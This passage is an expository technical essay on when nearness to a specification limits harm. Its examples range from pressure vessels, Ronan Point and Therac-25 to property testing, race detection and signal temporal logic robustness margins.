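# When being close to a safe specification is nearly as good, and when it is not

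## Specifications, distance and harm

A specification is the set of behaviours that a system may have. For example, it may require that a lift never moves with its doors open, or that a program answers every request. Under a plain specification, a behaviour is either allowed or not. Real systems often miss their specifications by a little: sensors drift, operators press the wrong key, and trained classifiers get a small share of inputs wrong. Researchers in several fields have therefore developed measures of how far a system is from meeting its specification. In property testing, a branch of theoretical computer science, they measure the share of an object that would have to change to meet the specification. In runtime verification, which means checking systems while they run, they measure the margin that remains before the system breaks a rule. In machine learning, robustness certification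 means proving how much an input can be disturbed without changing the output.

These all measure closeness, but the people who rely on them usually care about how much damage the system can do. Whether a small distance guarantees a small harm depends on the specification, the measure, and physical facts that appear in neither. Sometimes a theorem establishes this guarantee. In other cases, a system that nearly follows the rule is as dangerous as one that ignores it.

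### Traces and distances

A trace is the recorded sequence of states or events in one run of a system. In *A Behavioral Notion of Robustness for Software Systems*, Zhang, Garlan and Kang (2020) define a system's behaviour as the set of all traces it can produce. In their account, the system satisfies a property only if the property permits every trace in that set, so a single forbidden trace is enough for failure, however many permitted traces there are.

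For systems that run without end, a trace is an infinite sequence. A safety property is a rule that something bad never happens, so any violation shows after finitely many steps. Kupferman's *Variations on Safety* gives the example that each message receives an acknowledgement in the next cycle. A liveness property is a rule that something good eventually happens, such as every request getting an answer, and no finite record can show that it has been violated. The two kinds of property respond differently when errors become arbitrarily small.

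To speak of being close to a specification S, one first needs a distance d(x, y) between any two behaviours. The distance from a behaviour x to the specification is then the distance to the nearest allowed behaviour:

d(x, S) = inf { d(x, y) : y in S }

Here "inf" is the smallest of the distances, or the value they approach if none is smallest. A behaviour is ε-close to S if its distance from S is at most ε, and ε-far otherwise. S does not determine which d to use. Two traces may count as close because they differ in few places, or because they never differ by much, and these two notions can rank the same pair of traces in opposite orders of closeness to S.

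### The harm curve

Harm is a second function, H(x), which gives the size of the loss that behaviour x causes. Whoever writes a specification normally considers harm when setting the boundary, but the text states only the boundary. A 100 bar limit on a tank reads the same whether the steel gives way just above 100 bar or gives way far above it and the designer wanted a large safety margin.

The harm curve connects the two functions. It is the worst harm possible among behaviours within distance ε of the specification:

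h(ε) = sup { H(x) : d(x, S) ≤ ε }

where "sup" is the largest value, or the value that the harms approach if none is largest. If the specification is itself safe, h(0) is zero, and the interesting part is what happens just to the right of zero. The curve can never fall as ε grows, because a larger allowance admits every behaviour that a smaller one admitted.

The most convenient bound on harm is proportional to the distance ε: h(ε) ≤ Lε for some constant L. Halving the distance then halves the bound. Control engineers use a similar idea when they call a system robust if small deviations in its input produce only small deviations in its output. Zhang and colleagues note that this notion of robustness belongs to continuous dynamics and suits the discrete behaviour of software poorly. The size of L also matters, because a very large L makes the bound too loose to be useful.

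Harm may also stay at zero up to some distance from the specification and then jump. Within that tolerance, nearly satisfying the specification is exactly as good as satisfying it, whereas if harm were proportional to distance, even a small miss would do some harm. But to rely on the tolerance, someone has to know where it ends.

If the jump is at zero, the specification is brittle under the chosen measure. Behaviours at every positive distance, however small, can then cause some fixed amount of harm, so getting closer does not guarantee harm below that amount unless the distance is exactly zero.

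In the oddest case, harm is greater near the specification than far from it. Suppose a tank bursts a little above 100 bar, and the specification requires its gauge to show the true pressure. Let the distance be the gauge's constant error. If the gauge reads 60 bar low, it is obviously wrong and the operators take it out of service. If it reads only 5 bar low, they trust it, and when they hold the reading at 100 the tank is really at 105. A repair that cuts the error from 60 bar to 5 therefore makes the plant more dangerous. Because h(ε) takes the worst case over all distances up to ε, it rises at small ε and stays high. The fall in harm at larger distances shows up only in a plot of the worst harm at exactly distance ε.

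### One reading of 101 bar

Suppose a tank must stay at or below 100 bar, and in a trace of 10,000 pressure readings, one is 101 bar and the rest are within the limit. The share of the trace that would have to change to meet the limit is 0.0001, which is also the observed error rate. The margin, the limit minus the highest reading, is minus 1 bar.

The first and third figures agree here, but they measure different things. The share describes this record exactly, and changing one entry would make the record clean. The error rate estimates how the tank will behave in future, and one event is little evidence for that. If the readings are independent, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.0000025 to about 0.00056.

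Now suppose that the tank is one of two vessels, which differ only in the strength of the steel.

| | Vessel that bursts at 150 bar | Vessel that bursts at 101 bar |
|---|---|---|
| Share of readings to change | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Margin | −1 bar | −1 bar |
| Observed error rate | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Harm | none | total |

No formula can produce the fourth row from the first three alone. The missing number is the bursting pressure, a fact about steel that the specification does not contain.

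The harm curves show more than the single trace does. If distance is how far the highest reading exceeds the limit, the strong vessel's curve is flat up to 50 bar and then jumps to total loss, while the weak vessel's jumps at 1 bar. Both have a tolerance, though the weak vessel's is too small to offer much protection. The rule would be brittle under this measure only if a vessel could burst at any pressure above 100 bar, however slight the excess.

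If distance is measured instead by the share of readings that break the rule, the strong vessel loses its advantage. In a record of 10,000 readings, a trace with one bad reading is at distance 0.0001 whether that reading is 101 or 200, so the worst behaviour at that distance destroys either vessel. No smaller distance above zero is possible in a record of that length. In a record of a million readings, however, one bad reading is at distance 0.000001, and it can still be the one at which the vessel bursts. If records can be of any length, the rule is therefore brittle under this measure for both vessels. The same rule can be forgiving under one measure of distance and brittle under another.

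Knowing more about the system can solve part of this problem. Suppose the pressure changes by at most 2 bar from one reading to the next. A climb from 100 to 150 bar then puts at least 25 readings above the limit, so in a record of 10,000 readings, any trace with less than a 0.0025 share above the limit is harmless to the strong vessel. Knowing the maximum change per reading lets us use the number of errors to bound their size. This does not help with the weak vessel, which a single step can burst. Even for the strong vessel, the guarantee weakens as the record gets longer. With ten million readings, the share must be below 0.0000025 to rule out a burst.

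### Cliff edges and disproportionate collapse

Engineers outside computer science have long had terms for these jumps. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safety glossary uses "cliff edge effect" for a small change in a parameter or input that abruptly moves a facility from one state to another, with severely abnormal results. The IAEA's *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* requires that a plant be designed so that a small deviation in a plant parameter does not cause such an effect, and that it have an adequate margin against external hazards.

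The IAEA's own example is a flood wall. Water just below the top of the wall does no damage inside, and water just above it pours into the site. This is the flat curve with a jump. In a guide on external hazards other than earthquakes, the agency recommends that designers establish the severity at which the jump, or cliff, would occur, the load that would trigger it and the probability of a hazard that large. It then recommends testing the design against loads beyond those it was built for, for example by multiplying the design load by a factor. The agency accepts that cliffs exist and asks for designs that keep a distance from them, with measures to limit the damage if one is reached.

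European structural rules also require harm to be in proportion to its cause. The first-generation text, as reproduced in *Steel Buildings in Europe*, requires that events such as explosions, impacts and the consequences of human error do not damage a structure to an extent "disproportionate to the original cause". The successor text, presented by Formichi (2025) in *The Second Generation Eurocodes*, uses the same phrase to define robustness and extends the rule to unforeseen adverse events. Its example of disproportionate damage is progressive collapse, in which one local failure sets off the next. In the terms used here, the rule calls for a harm curve without a steep early rise. However, it gives no value for the constant L, and a note to the clause states that ordinary design under the Eurocodes is assumed to provide enough robustness for most structures. Designers of those structures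 can therefore comply by presuming that the curve has the required shape, without calculating it.

Formichi's example is Ronan Point, a 22-storey block of flats in east London built from large prefabricated concrete panels. Early on 16 May 1968, a tenant on the 18th floor lit a match, and gas from a leaking connection exploded. The explosion was modest. According to the BBC's *Ronan Point*, the tenant had minor burns, and the official inquiry took her unburst eardrums as evidence that the blast was weak. But it pushed out the load-bearing wall at the side of the flat. According to Building's *What went wrong and why* (1968), the floor slabs above then lost their support and fell, and their weight and impact brought down that corner of the tower to the podium. *Ronan Point Apartment Tower Collapse and its Effect on Building Codes* (2005) reports that four people died and 17 were injured, one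 of whom died later.

If distance is the amount of structure that the first event removes, the harm at Ronan Point jumped from nothing to the collapse of a whole corner of the building when one flat lost part of its outer wall. Distance can also be measured from the legal requirements of the time. Hansard (1968) records the housing minister, Anthony Greenwood, telling Parliament that the local authority had certified compliance with the by-laws then in force, and that those requirements had turned out to be unsatisfactory. On paper, then, the tower was at distance zero from its specification, and it still partly collapsed. Being close to a specification does not help when h(0), the harm possible even when the specification is fully met, is above zero.

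Sources differ on how closely Ronan Point matched its description on paper. The inquiry found that the collapse was inherent in the design and not due to faulty workmanship. But the 2005 paper describes the tower as deeply flawed in both design and construction, and the BBC reports that builders of such blocks often left out bolts and packed joints with rubbish and newspaper instead of concrete. Ronan Point is therefore weaker evidence about fully compliant buildings than the minister's account suggests. It is still equally good evidence of a jump, since poor joints are one way a curve becomes steep.

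There were two kinds of remedy. Cutting off the gas made the first deviation less likely. The inquiry's structural advice was to tie the panels together with steel and arrange them so that loads could take another path if one part failed. Only this second remedy changes the harm curve, because it reduces the damage each explosion does while leaving explosions as likely as before.

Software designers face the same choice. Zhang and colleagues model a radiotherapy machine similar to the Therac-25, a device that killed patients with overdoses. Its X-ray mode uses roughly 100 times the current of its electron mode and needs a spreader in the beam to weaken it. If the operator selects a mode, confirms it and fires, as intended, the model never fires the X-ray beam without the spreader. But an operator might select X-ray by mistake, move the cursor back up, select electrons, confirm and fire. This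 sequence has only two more keystrokes than a correct one, yet the machine may still be switching modes when it fires, with the beam at X-ray strength and the spreader already out of the way. The redesigned interface allows firing only after the switch is complete, so the mistake no longer leads to an overdose, even though operators make it as often as before.

### Average-case and worst-case guarantees

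The harm curve gives the worst case over every behaviour within the stated distance, including behaviours that may never occur. An average-case guarantee bounds the expected harm, or the chance of harm, when circumstances follow a stated probability distribution. The two can give very different results for the same system. If each reading breaks the limit with probability p, and one bad reading causes harm of at most C, the expected harm per reading is at most pC. That bound falls to zero in proportion to p, even for the vessel that bursts at 101 bar, where any positive share of errors means total loss in the worst case.

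That makes the average-case bound attractive, but it is useful only if C is finite and not too large, and if the probability p still holds when the system goes into use. Even then, small expected harms add up over a long run. The European rules use both kinds of guarantee. Formichi gives their central target as a reliability index of 3.8 over a 50-year design life, or a probability of failure of about 0.00007. That figure excludes gross human error, for which the code makes no allowance. The robustness clause applies when something has gone wrong that the probabilities left out.

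Control software in a car has to finish each computation by a deadline, and designers traditionally require that it never miss one. In *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, Xu, Ganguli and colleagues argue that analysis based on a cautious estimate of the longest running time is often far too pessimistic, because such delays are extremely rare. A looser rule, that at least m of every k consecutive computations finish on time, limits the number of misses but does not specify when they may occur. A miss may not matter while the car is cruising steadily but can be dangerous during a sharp correction. Xu and colleagues therefore measure how far the vehicle's path departs from the path it would have taken with every deadline met. This distance is harder to compute than a count of misses, but it is much more closely related to the risk of injury.

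## Distance as the share of a system that must change

Some objects are too large to check in full, such as a log with billions of entries or the complete table of a function's values. In property testing, an algorithm reads a small random part of such an object and decides whether the whole has a given property, which here serves as the specification. It cannot detect every fault, because the only fault may lie in a part it never reads. Researchers therefore require it to catch only objects that are a substantial distance from having the property, measured by the share of entries that must change.

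An ε-tester is a randomised algorithm that accepts every object with the property and rejects, with high probability, every object that is ε-far from it. This probability is usually at least two thirds, and repeating the test raises it. Objects that lack the property but lie within ε of it are in what *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (Gaudel, Lassaigne and colleagues, 2013) calls a "gray area", where the tester may accept or reject them.

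In return, the tester can be very fast. For the tank with the 100 bar limit, suppose the tester checks 300 pressure readings chosen at random. If more than 1 per cent of the readings break the rule, the chance that all 300 look fine is below 0.05, however long the trace is. But the earlier trace, with one reading of 101 bar among 10,000, passes about 97 per cent of the time. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm curve near zero, which the test does not measure.

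### Tolerant testing

An ordinary tester may reject an object for one faulty entry, which is a problem for anyone who can accept a few. Parnas, Ron and Rubinfeld defined two stronger tasks in *Tolerant Property Testing and Distance Approximation* (2004). A tolerant tester has two thresholds, ε₁ and a larger ε₂, and must with high probability accept every object that is ε₁-close and reject every object that is ε₂-far. A distance-approximation algorithm must estimate the distance itself.

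*Let's Try to Be More Tolerant* (Ron, 2025) explains that tolerant testing and distance estimation are nearly interchangeable. An estimate accurate to within half the gap between a tolerant test's two thresholds is enough to decide whether the test should accept. Conversely, a tolerant test with thresholds of 1/3 and 2/3 rules out either the top third or the bottom third of the possible distances, and repeating this on the remaining range narrows it to any desired width.

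An ordinary tester cannot replace either. Fiat and Ron (2020), in *On Efficient Distance Approximation for Graph Properties*, point out that it may accept or reject objects that are close to the property but do not have it. Some testers happen to be slightly tolerant. If a tester makes q queries, each equally likely to read any entry, and the share of bad entries is far below 1/q, it will probably read only good entries and accept.

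Full tolerance can be far harder to achieve. *Tolerant Versus Intolerant Testing for Boolean Properties* (Fischer and Fortnow, 2006) gives a simple example. The input should consist of n − 1 identical copies of a function f on the numbers 1 to n, and one copy of its inverse g. A tester picks random values of i, checks that f(g(i)) and g(f(i)) both equal i, and checks that the copies of f agree. A tolerant tester must also accept inputs in which g is garbage, because g makes up only 1/n of the input. It therefore has the hard task of determining from f alone whether an inverse exists.

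Fischer and Fortnow then applied the idea to strings of bits. They constructed a property that has, for every ε, an ordinary ε-test whose number of queries does not depend on the string's length n. But any tolerant test for it that rejects at distance 1/4 needs more than n^c queries for some constant c above zero, however small a fixed share of errors it has to tolerate. Ron reports that Ben-Eliezer, Fischer, Levi and Rothblum later raised the bound almost to n.

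In the example with the inverse, a tiny share of the object provides the only quick way to check all the other entries. Destroying that share adds almost no distance but makes the quick check impossible.

The gap also appears for properties that nobody designed to produce it. A Boolean function is monotone if switching an input bit from 0 to 1 never switches the output from 1 to 0. Testers that fix all their queries in advance can check monotonicity on n input bits using a number of queries that grows roughly as √n. Pallavoor, Raskhodnikova and Waingarten (2019), in *Approximating the Distance to Monotonicity of Boolean Functions*, proved that tolerant testers of the same kind can need exponentially many when ε₂/ε₁ is substantially below √n. Dense graphs are more favourable. Fiat and Ron cite a theorem of Fischer and Newman that every graph property testable with a number of queries independent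 of the graph's size also allows distance approximation with a size-independent number of queries, although the general bound on that number is enormous.

### What counts as one change

Most of this work uses Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two sequences of equal length differ. Edit distance also allows insertions and deletions. Suppose a trace of 10,000 events should alternate between request and grant, beginning with a request. The recorder starts one event late, so the log begins with a grant. Every position is wrong, and the Hamming distance from the specification, as a share of the trace, is 1, the largest possible. Inserting a request at the front and deleting the last event repairs the log, so the edit distance is 2 in 10,000, or 0.0002. Edit distance is the better guide to harm here because the system behaved correctly.

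A third measure, edit distance with moves, also allows a whole block of events to be moved in one step. If a trace should contain 5,000 inspections followed by 5,000 rocket firings, but the crew does all the firings first, every position is wrong and the Hamming distance is 1. The ordinary edit distance is also 1, because deleting the 5,000 firings at the front and inserting 5,000 at the end takes 10,000 steps. With moves, one step repairs the trace, so the distance is only 0.0001, even though every rocket was fired before any inspection.

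In general, if one measure never gives a larger distance than another, it admits at least as many behaviours within any ε, so by definition its harm curve is at least as high. Gaudel and colleagues report that allowing moves makes the testers for a large class of rules on sequences simpler and more efficient. Allowing moves also weakens the guarantee about harm.

The distance also depends on the denominator. Ron divides the number of changed edges by n² for dense graphs, where n is the number of vertices, and by an upper bound on the number of edges for sparse graphs. A network of 1,000 stations with no links needs 999 links to become connected. Its distance from being connected is about 0.001 by the first measure, and about 0.5 by the second if the bound is 2,000 links. At ε = 0.01, a tester using the first measure could accept every network of this size without examining it.

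Finally, the entries need not count equally. A program may be wrong on 1 per cent of its possible inputs, but those inputs may make up 90 per cent of the requests it receives. Its distance from correctness is 0.01 if all inputs are weighted equally and 0.9 if they are weighted by how often they occur. In the distribution-free model that Ron describes, the tester receives samples from an unknown distribution, which also sets the weights. Some rules remain easy to test in this model. For example, if a rule forbids k given events from occurring in a given order, with or without others in between, a number of samples proportional to k/ε is enough under any distribution. The test result applies to future use only if future inputs follow the same distribution, and an opponent who picks the inputs can change it.

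### Correcting a nearly linear function

For some specifications, such as linearity, closeness is almost as good as compliance. Let f be a function on the whole numbers modulo N, or on any other domain with addition and subtraction. It is linear if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all x and y, as with multiplication by a fixed number. Suppose a program f agrees with a linear function g on all but a share δ of inputs. Without correction, the program is wrong every time on those remaining inputs, which may be the only ones its user needs.

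The remedy is to avoid asking for f(x) directly. Choose r at random, with every value equally likely, and compute

f(x + r) − f(r)

The input r is uniformly random, and so is x + r, because adding a fixed x only shifts the values around. Each is bad with probability at most δ, so the chance that at least one is bad is at most 2δ. If neither is bad, the result is g(x + r) − g(r), which equals g(x) because g is linear. The answer is therefore right with probability at least 1 − 2δ at every x, including those where f itself is always wrong. This holds even if an adversary chose x, provided that f is fixed before r is drawn.

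With δ = 0.01, a single attempt is right at least 98 per cent of the time. Taking a majority vote over independent attempts reduces the chance of a wrong result to at most about 1 in 840 with three attempts, 1 in 13,000 with five and 1 in 2.6 million with nine. Nine attempts take 18 calls to the program. The method needs δ below 1/4, because otherwise the bound does not guarantee that each attempt is right more than half the time.

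A user still has to find out whether f is close to linear. The Blum-Luby-Rubinfeld test picks random x and y and checks whether f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y). For functions from strings of bits to single bits, a function that is ε-far from linear fails each check with probability at least ε. If ε = 0.01, it passes all of 300 independent checks with probability below 0.05. A few hundred random checks can thus give the user a bound on the error at every input.

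This works because a linear function's value at any point can be computed from its values at many other pairs of points. Fischer and Fortnow use the same trick inside their tester, which reads an entry of a possibly damaged code by combining two random entries. However, correction leads to the nearest linear function, which may be the wrong one. If a program should multiply by 7 but almost always multiplies by 8, the corrected version multiplies by 8 on every input, which still satisfies the specification "is linear".

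### Nearly sorted lists

Sorted lists matter because binary search is so fast on them. To find a value, the search looks at the middle entry, discards the half of the list that cannot contain the value, and repeats. A million entries take about 20 steps. One might expect a search in a nearly sorted list to find most of the items still, but this is false. Ron gives the list

1, 2, …, n/2 − 1, n, n/2, …, n − 1

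in which the largest value has slipped into the middle. Changing that one entry sorts the list, so the distance is 1/n. Yet every search for a value in the upper half starts at the middle, finds something larger than its target and turns the wrong way. Half the items are lost. As n grows, the distance falls to zero and the loss does not, so sortedness is brittle for this use.

The converse does hold. If binary search finds most of the items, the list is nearly sorted. Take two items that the search finds, at positions i and j with i before j. The two searches check the same entries until they reach some position p, with i ≤ p ≤ j, where they go in different directions or one of them ends. Since both succeed, the value at i is at most the value at p, which is at most the value at j. All the items that the search finds are therefore in the right order, and we can sort the list by changing only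 the others.

Ergün, Kannan and colleagues used this fact to build a spot-checker, a quick test of a program's output. It picks 2/ε random positions, searches for the value at each, and rejects the list if any search ends at a different position. With ε = 0.01 and a million items, that takes 200 searches and roughly 4,000 reads. A list that is ε-far from sorted passes with probability below 0.14. The list with one slipped item is extremely close to sorted, but the test is practically certain to reject it, because half of all searches in it fail. The test in effect samples the harm directly, by running searches and seeing whether they fail, so passing it is more reassuring than a small distance would be. For the same reason, the share of searches that fail does not estimate distance. Half the searches also fail in the list 2, 1, 4, 3, and so on, whose distance from sorted is 1/2.

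The weak point is the fixed middle entry, which every search consults. Dixit, Raskhodnikova and colleagues (2016), in *Erasure-Resilient Property Testing*, ran into it from another direction. They wanted testers that still work when an adversary has erased some entries, and erasing the middle one disables the spot-checker. Their solution was to randomise the search, so that no single entry is essential. (They do the same for the Lipschitz property, which has uses in privacy.)

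The same change makes ordinary lookups more robust. Each search picks a random entry of the remaining range instead of the middle one. A wrong entry d places from the target can misdirect the search only if the search picks it before any of the other d positions from there to the target, and the probability of that is 1/(d + 1). On average, one wrong entry misdirects fewer than 2 ln n searches across all targets. In a list of a million items, that is fewer than 28, compared with half a million when the search always picks the middle entry. If a share ε of the entries is wrong, the expected share of lost items is at most ε(1 + 2 ln n), or under 3 per cent for ε = 0.001. This bound is proportional to distance, and its constant grows only slowly with the length of the list. The specification and the measure stay the same, and only the program that uses the list changes.

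### One extra edge in a lock order

A program that does several things at once runs them as threads, which share memory. Programmers use locks to keep the threads from interfering with each other. Only one thread can hold a lock at a time, and any other that tries to take it has to wait. If one thread holds lock A and waits for B while another holds B and waits for A, both wait forever, which is called a deadlock.

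A standard precaution against deadlock is to number the locks and require every thread to take them in increasing order. The possible requests form a graph, with an edge from one lock to another whenever some thread may request the second while holding the first. Under the rule, every edge leads to a higher number. A deadlock needs a circle of threads, each waiting for a lock that the next one holds. The edges between those locks would then form a cycle, which is impossible because the numbers cannot rise at every step and still return to the start.

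With 1,000 locks, the rule permits 499,500 edges. If one more edge is added, from lock 1,000 back to lock 1, a thread that holds lock 1 and wants lock 1,000 can deadlock with a thread that holds lock 1,000 and wants lock 1. The distance from the specification is one millionth of the entries in the graph's table of edges, and it shrinks as the number of locks grows, but the deadlock is just as complete. A tester that checked 1,000 random pairs of locks would have a 0.2 per cent chance of finding the bad one.

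The extra edge makes a deadlock possible but not certain. The two threads have to reach their locks at the wrong moment, and a program may run for months before they do. The expected harm may then be small, even though the worst case is a complete stop. But there is little reason to use an approximate check here, since a computer can do an exact search for circles in a graph of this size in a fraction of a second.

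### Race detection with a fixed number of samples

Exact checks are less practical for the execution traces of large programs. A data race occurs when two threads access the same memory location, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing forces one access to come before the other. Suppose two threads each add 10 to an account that holds 100. If both read 100 before either writes, both write 110, and one deposit is lost. Changing one access can remove the race, so a trace of a billion events with a single race is within a billionth of a race-free trace, even though the account balance is wrong.

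The usual race detectors examine every event, which slows programs so much that developers mostly limit them to in-house testing. Al Thokair, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Race Detection with O(1) Samples*, built RPT, a property tester for races. The number of events it analyses does not depend on the trace's length. RPT examines random stretches of the trace and reports a race if any stretch contains one. A race-free trace never triggers a report, because whether two events race depends only on the events between them, all of which lie in the same stretch. If at least a share ε of the events would have to change to make the trace race-free, RPT reports a race with probability at least 1 − δ.

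The difficult part is showing that a trace far from race-free contains many races within short stretches. Otherwise, the two halves of every race might be too far apart for any sample to include both.

1. Any two race-free pieces of trace can follow one another safely with a short connector between them. In the connector, every thread in turn takes and releases one common lock, twice over, which forces everything before it to precede everything after it. With T threads and at most h locks held at once, it needs at most m = 4T + 2h events.
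2. Read the trace until the first race appears, leave a gap of about m events, and start again. If this yields u racy pieces, overwriting m events at each of them with connectors makes the whole trace race-free. A trace of n events that needs at least εn changes must therefore contain at least εn/m such pieces.
3. The pieces do not overlap, so at most half of that number can be longer than 2m/ε events. At least εn/2m of them are shorter.
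4. Each short piece fits inside many stretches of length 4m/ε. Counting these, and allowing for stretches that contain several pieces, shows that a random stretch contains a race with probability at least 2ε/15.

RPT therefore reads traces shorter than 12m/ε events in full. From longer traces, it samples 15 ln(1/δ)/(2ε) stretches of 4m/ε events each, for a total of 30m ln(1/δ)/ε² events. For 16 threads that hold at most one lock at a time, m is 66. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, RPT samples about 1,727 stretches of 26,400 events, or about 46 million events before it merges overlaps. This total is large, although it does not depend on the trace length, and it grows a hundredfold if ε falls to 0.001.

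Al Thokair and colleagues ran their detector, RPT, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1 on 149 traces from 90 programs. The traces ranged from one million to 2.8 billion events, with a median of about 135 million. They compared RPT with FastTrack, which checks every event, and Pacer, an earlier detector set to sample 3 per cent of the trace. RPT was the fastest of the three on long traces, and its lead grew with trace length. It often found races in traces whose distance was far below what the theorem covers, including traces where FastTrack gave only about one warning per ten million events. In 29 traces, fewer than 5 per cent of the races were short enough to fit in a sampled stretch. RPT still reported a race in an average of 84 per cent of runs on these traces, and in every run on 21 of them.

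These results are partly due to sample size. On several traces of 135 million events, RPT read nearly 40 million, or 29 per cent, and a sample that large will catch most faults that occur more than a few times. The longest traces are a harder test. The luindex trace has 570 million events and one race, and RPT missed that race in all 50 runs. In raytracer, which has 2.8 billion events, RPT sampled 12.4 million, less than half a per cent, and found none of the seven races that FastTrack reported. Neither miss contradicts the theorem, since both traces are at a distance far below 0.01 from being race-free.

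A developer who gets no race report cannot conclude that the trace is race-free. Even a race-free trace would rule out races only in that one execution, because the same program may race when its threads run in a different order. Al Thokair and colleagues advise treating ε and δ as settings to lower step by step, as resources and experience allow. The developer can start debugging if a race turns up, and can be more confident in the code if none does as the settings fall.

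That confidence applies only to frequent races. If the trace were ε-far from race-free, the probability of a run without a report would be at most δ. To cover a single race among n events, ε would have to fall to 1/n. The formula would then give a sample size proportional to n², which is more events than the trace contains, so reading every event would take less work.

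## Distance as the margin before a rule is broken

Counting the entries that must change treats pressure readings of 101 bar and 200 bar the same when the limit is 100 bar. Engineers who monitor physical systems usually want to know how far a signal is from the limit, and many of their rules also contain deadlines. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for such rules. Its robustness margin is positive when a signal satisfies the rule and negative when the signal violates it. The margin's size indicates how far the signal is from changing the verdict. Koll, Rosulek and Abbas (2026) note in *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* that a margin of exactly zero is inconclusive.

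Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, motivated the idea with two signals that must rise above 10 within 2 time units whenever they drop below −10. A yes-or-no verdict is the same for both signals because both comply, but one only barely does, and a little noise makes it fail. They used metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust satisfaction of temporal logic over real-valued signals*, then presented several variants of the margin, which measure distance in time as well as in space.

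### Computing a margin

An STL rule consists of predicates joined by logical and temporal operators. A predicate compares a number h, computed from the signal, with zero. For "more than 2 metres away", h is the gap minus 2. The margin of a whole rule follows from the margins of its parts:

- For a predicate, the margin is the value of h at that moment.
- For "not A", it is minus the margin of A.
- For "A and B", it is the smaller of the two margins, and for "A or B" the larger.
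- For "always A" over a time window, it is the smallest margin of A in the window.
- For "eventually A" over a time window, it is the largest.

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 4 metres per second. A warning sounds at 1 second, and the car brakes at 4 m/s² from 1.5 seconds until it stops.

| Time (s) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (m) | 10.5 | 8.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
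| Gap minus 2 | 8.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Deceleration (m/s²) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Deceleration minus 3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | 1 | 1 | −3 |

The margin for the rule "always keep more than 2 metres away" is the smallest entry in the third row, which is 0.5 m. The second rule requires the car to brake at 3 m/s² or more within one second of the warning. Its margin is the largest entry in the last row between 1 and 2 seconds, which is 1 m/s².

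The operator "until" uses both minima and maxima. In an example from Koll and colleagues, a signal must be below 10 at some time between 4 and 9 seconds after the start, and stay at or above 0 until then. The readings are 3 at 0 seconds, 11 at 5, −2 at 7 and −3 at 10, so only those at 5 and 7 seconds fall in the window. For each of these, we take the smaller of its own margin for "below 10" and the smallest earlier margin for "at or above 0". This gives −1 at 5 seconds (the smaller of −1 and 3) and 3 at 7 seconds (the smaller of 12 and 3). The larger result is 3, so the signal satisfies the rule with margin 3.

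Testers use these numbers to look for faults. A test generator can work towards a violation by choosing inputs that lower the margin.

### Why small changes keep the verdict

Let x and y be two signals that differ by at most δ at every moment. Suppose that each predicate is Lipschitz, which means that its number h changes by at most L times the change in the signal. Das, Monir and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-Time Systems*, prove that the margin is then Lipschitz too:

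|ρ(x) − ρ(y)| ≤ Lδ

where ρ is the margin of the whole rule. The proof starts from the predicates and works upwards.

1. For a single predicate, the claim is the assumption itself.
2. "Not" changes the sign of both margins and leaves the size of their difference alone.
3. If every number in a list moves by at most Lδ, the smallest number in the list also moves by at most Lδ. The entry that used to be smallest has risen by no more than that, and no entry has fallen by more. The same holds for the largest.
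4. Every other operator takes minima and maxima, over parts of the rule or over moments in a window, so none of them can loosen the bound.

L is therefore the largest constant of any single predicate, regardless of the length of the trace or the number of clauses in the rule. By contrast, the guarantee for the strong pressure vessel was based on the share of bad readings and weakened as the record grew.

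For a predicate such as the gap minus 2, L is 1. A trace with margin 0.5 m therefore still satisfies the rule after any change that stays below 0.5 m at every moment, and a trace with margin −0.5 m still violates it after any such change.

Fainekos and Pappas distinguish this computed margin from the true distance between the trace and the nearest trace with the opposite verdict. The computed margin never overstates the true distance, but it can understate it. For example, every trace satisfies "the gap is at least 5 m or at most 5 m", so no change can break this rule, yet the computed margin is zero when the gap is exactly 5 m. When a trace satisfies its rule, understating the distance is safe because any change smaller than the computed margin still leaves the rule satisfied.

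### Small negative margins

When a trace violates its rule, the same error is unsafe because it understates how much the trace must change to comply. If L is 1, a margin of −0.1 m means that the trace must change by at least 0.1 m, but it may have to change by far more. Suppose a small robot must keep 2 metres from both walls of a corridor that is 3.8 metres wide. Its margin in the middle is only −0.1 m, even though no position in the corridor complies.

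Even for a simple rule, a small negative margin is a poor guide to harm. A margin of −0.1 m on the gap rule means that the car's smallest gap was 1.9 m, but the car may have been that close for a tenth of a second or for an hour, at walking pace or at full speed. As with the two pressure vessels, the margin also measures distance to the rule's boundary, not to the point where injury begins.

When rules conflict, choosing the smallest violation can be dangerous. Wu and Lyu (2026), in *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement*, simulate a car waiting at a red light while an out-of-control vehicle approaches from behind. The car should stay out of the emergency lane and keep 2 metres from both the vehicle behind and a cyclist in the opposite lane. A controller that minimises the sum of the violations turns slightly right and barely enters the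 emergency lane, which leaves the car exposed to a rear-end crash. A second controller may exceed the minimum violation by a set amount to minimise risk, computed as the probability of a collision times its severity times the other party's vulnerability. It accelerates further into the emergency lane, which breaks the lane rule by more but makes the car safer because it gets away sooner.

To estimate risk, Wu and Lyu needed predicted movements, masses, impact speeds and a measure of how well each road user is protected, none of which is in the rules. Their collision probability still depends partly on the rule, because they count a sampled future as a collision once the two parties come within the 2-metre safety distance.

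### Time-based and averaged margins

If the car in the earlier trace starts braking at 2 seconds instead of 1.5, the margin of the braking rule is still 1 m/s², because the car still brakes at 4 m/s² within the permitted second. But it stops 0.5 m from the obstacle instead of 2.5 m. If it starts braking another hundredth of a second later, the braking rule's margin drops from 1 to −3. This drop is consistent with the theorem, because even a tiny delay in sudden braking makes the signal differ from the original by the full 4 m/s² for a moment, which counts as a large distance under this measure.

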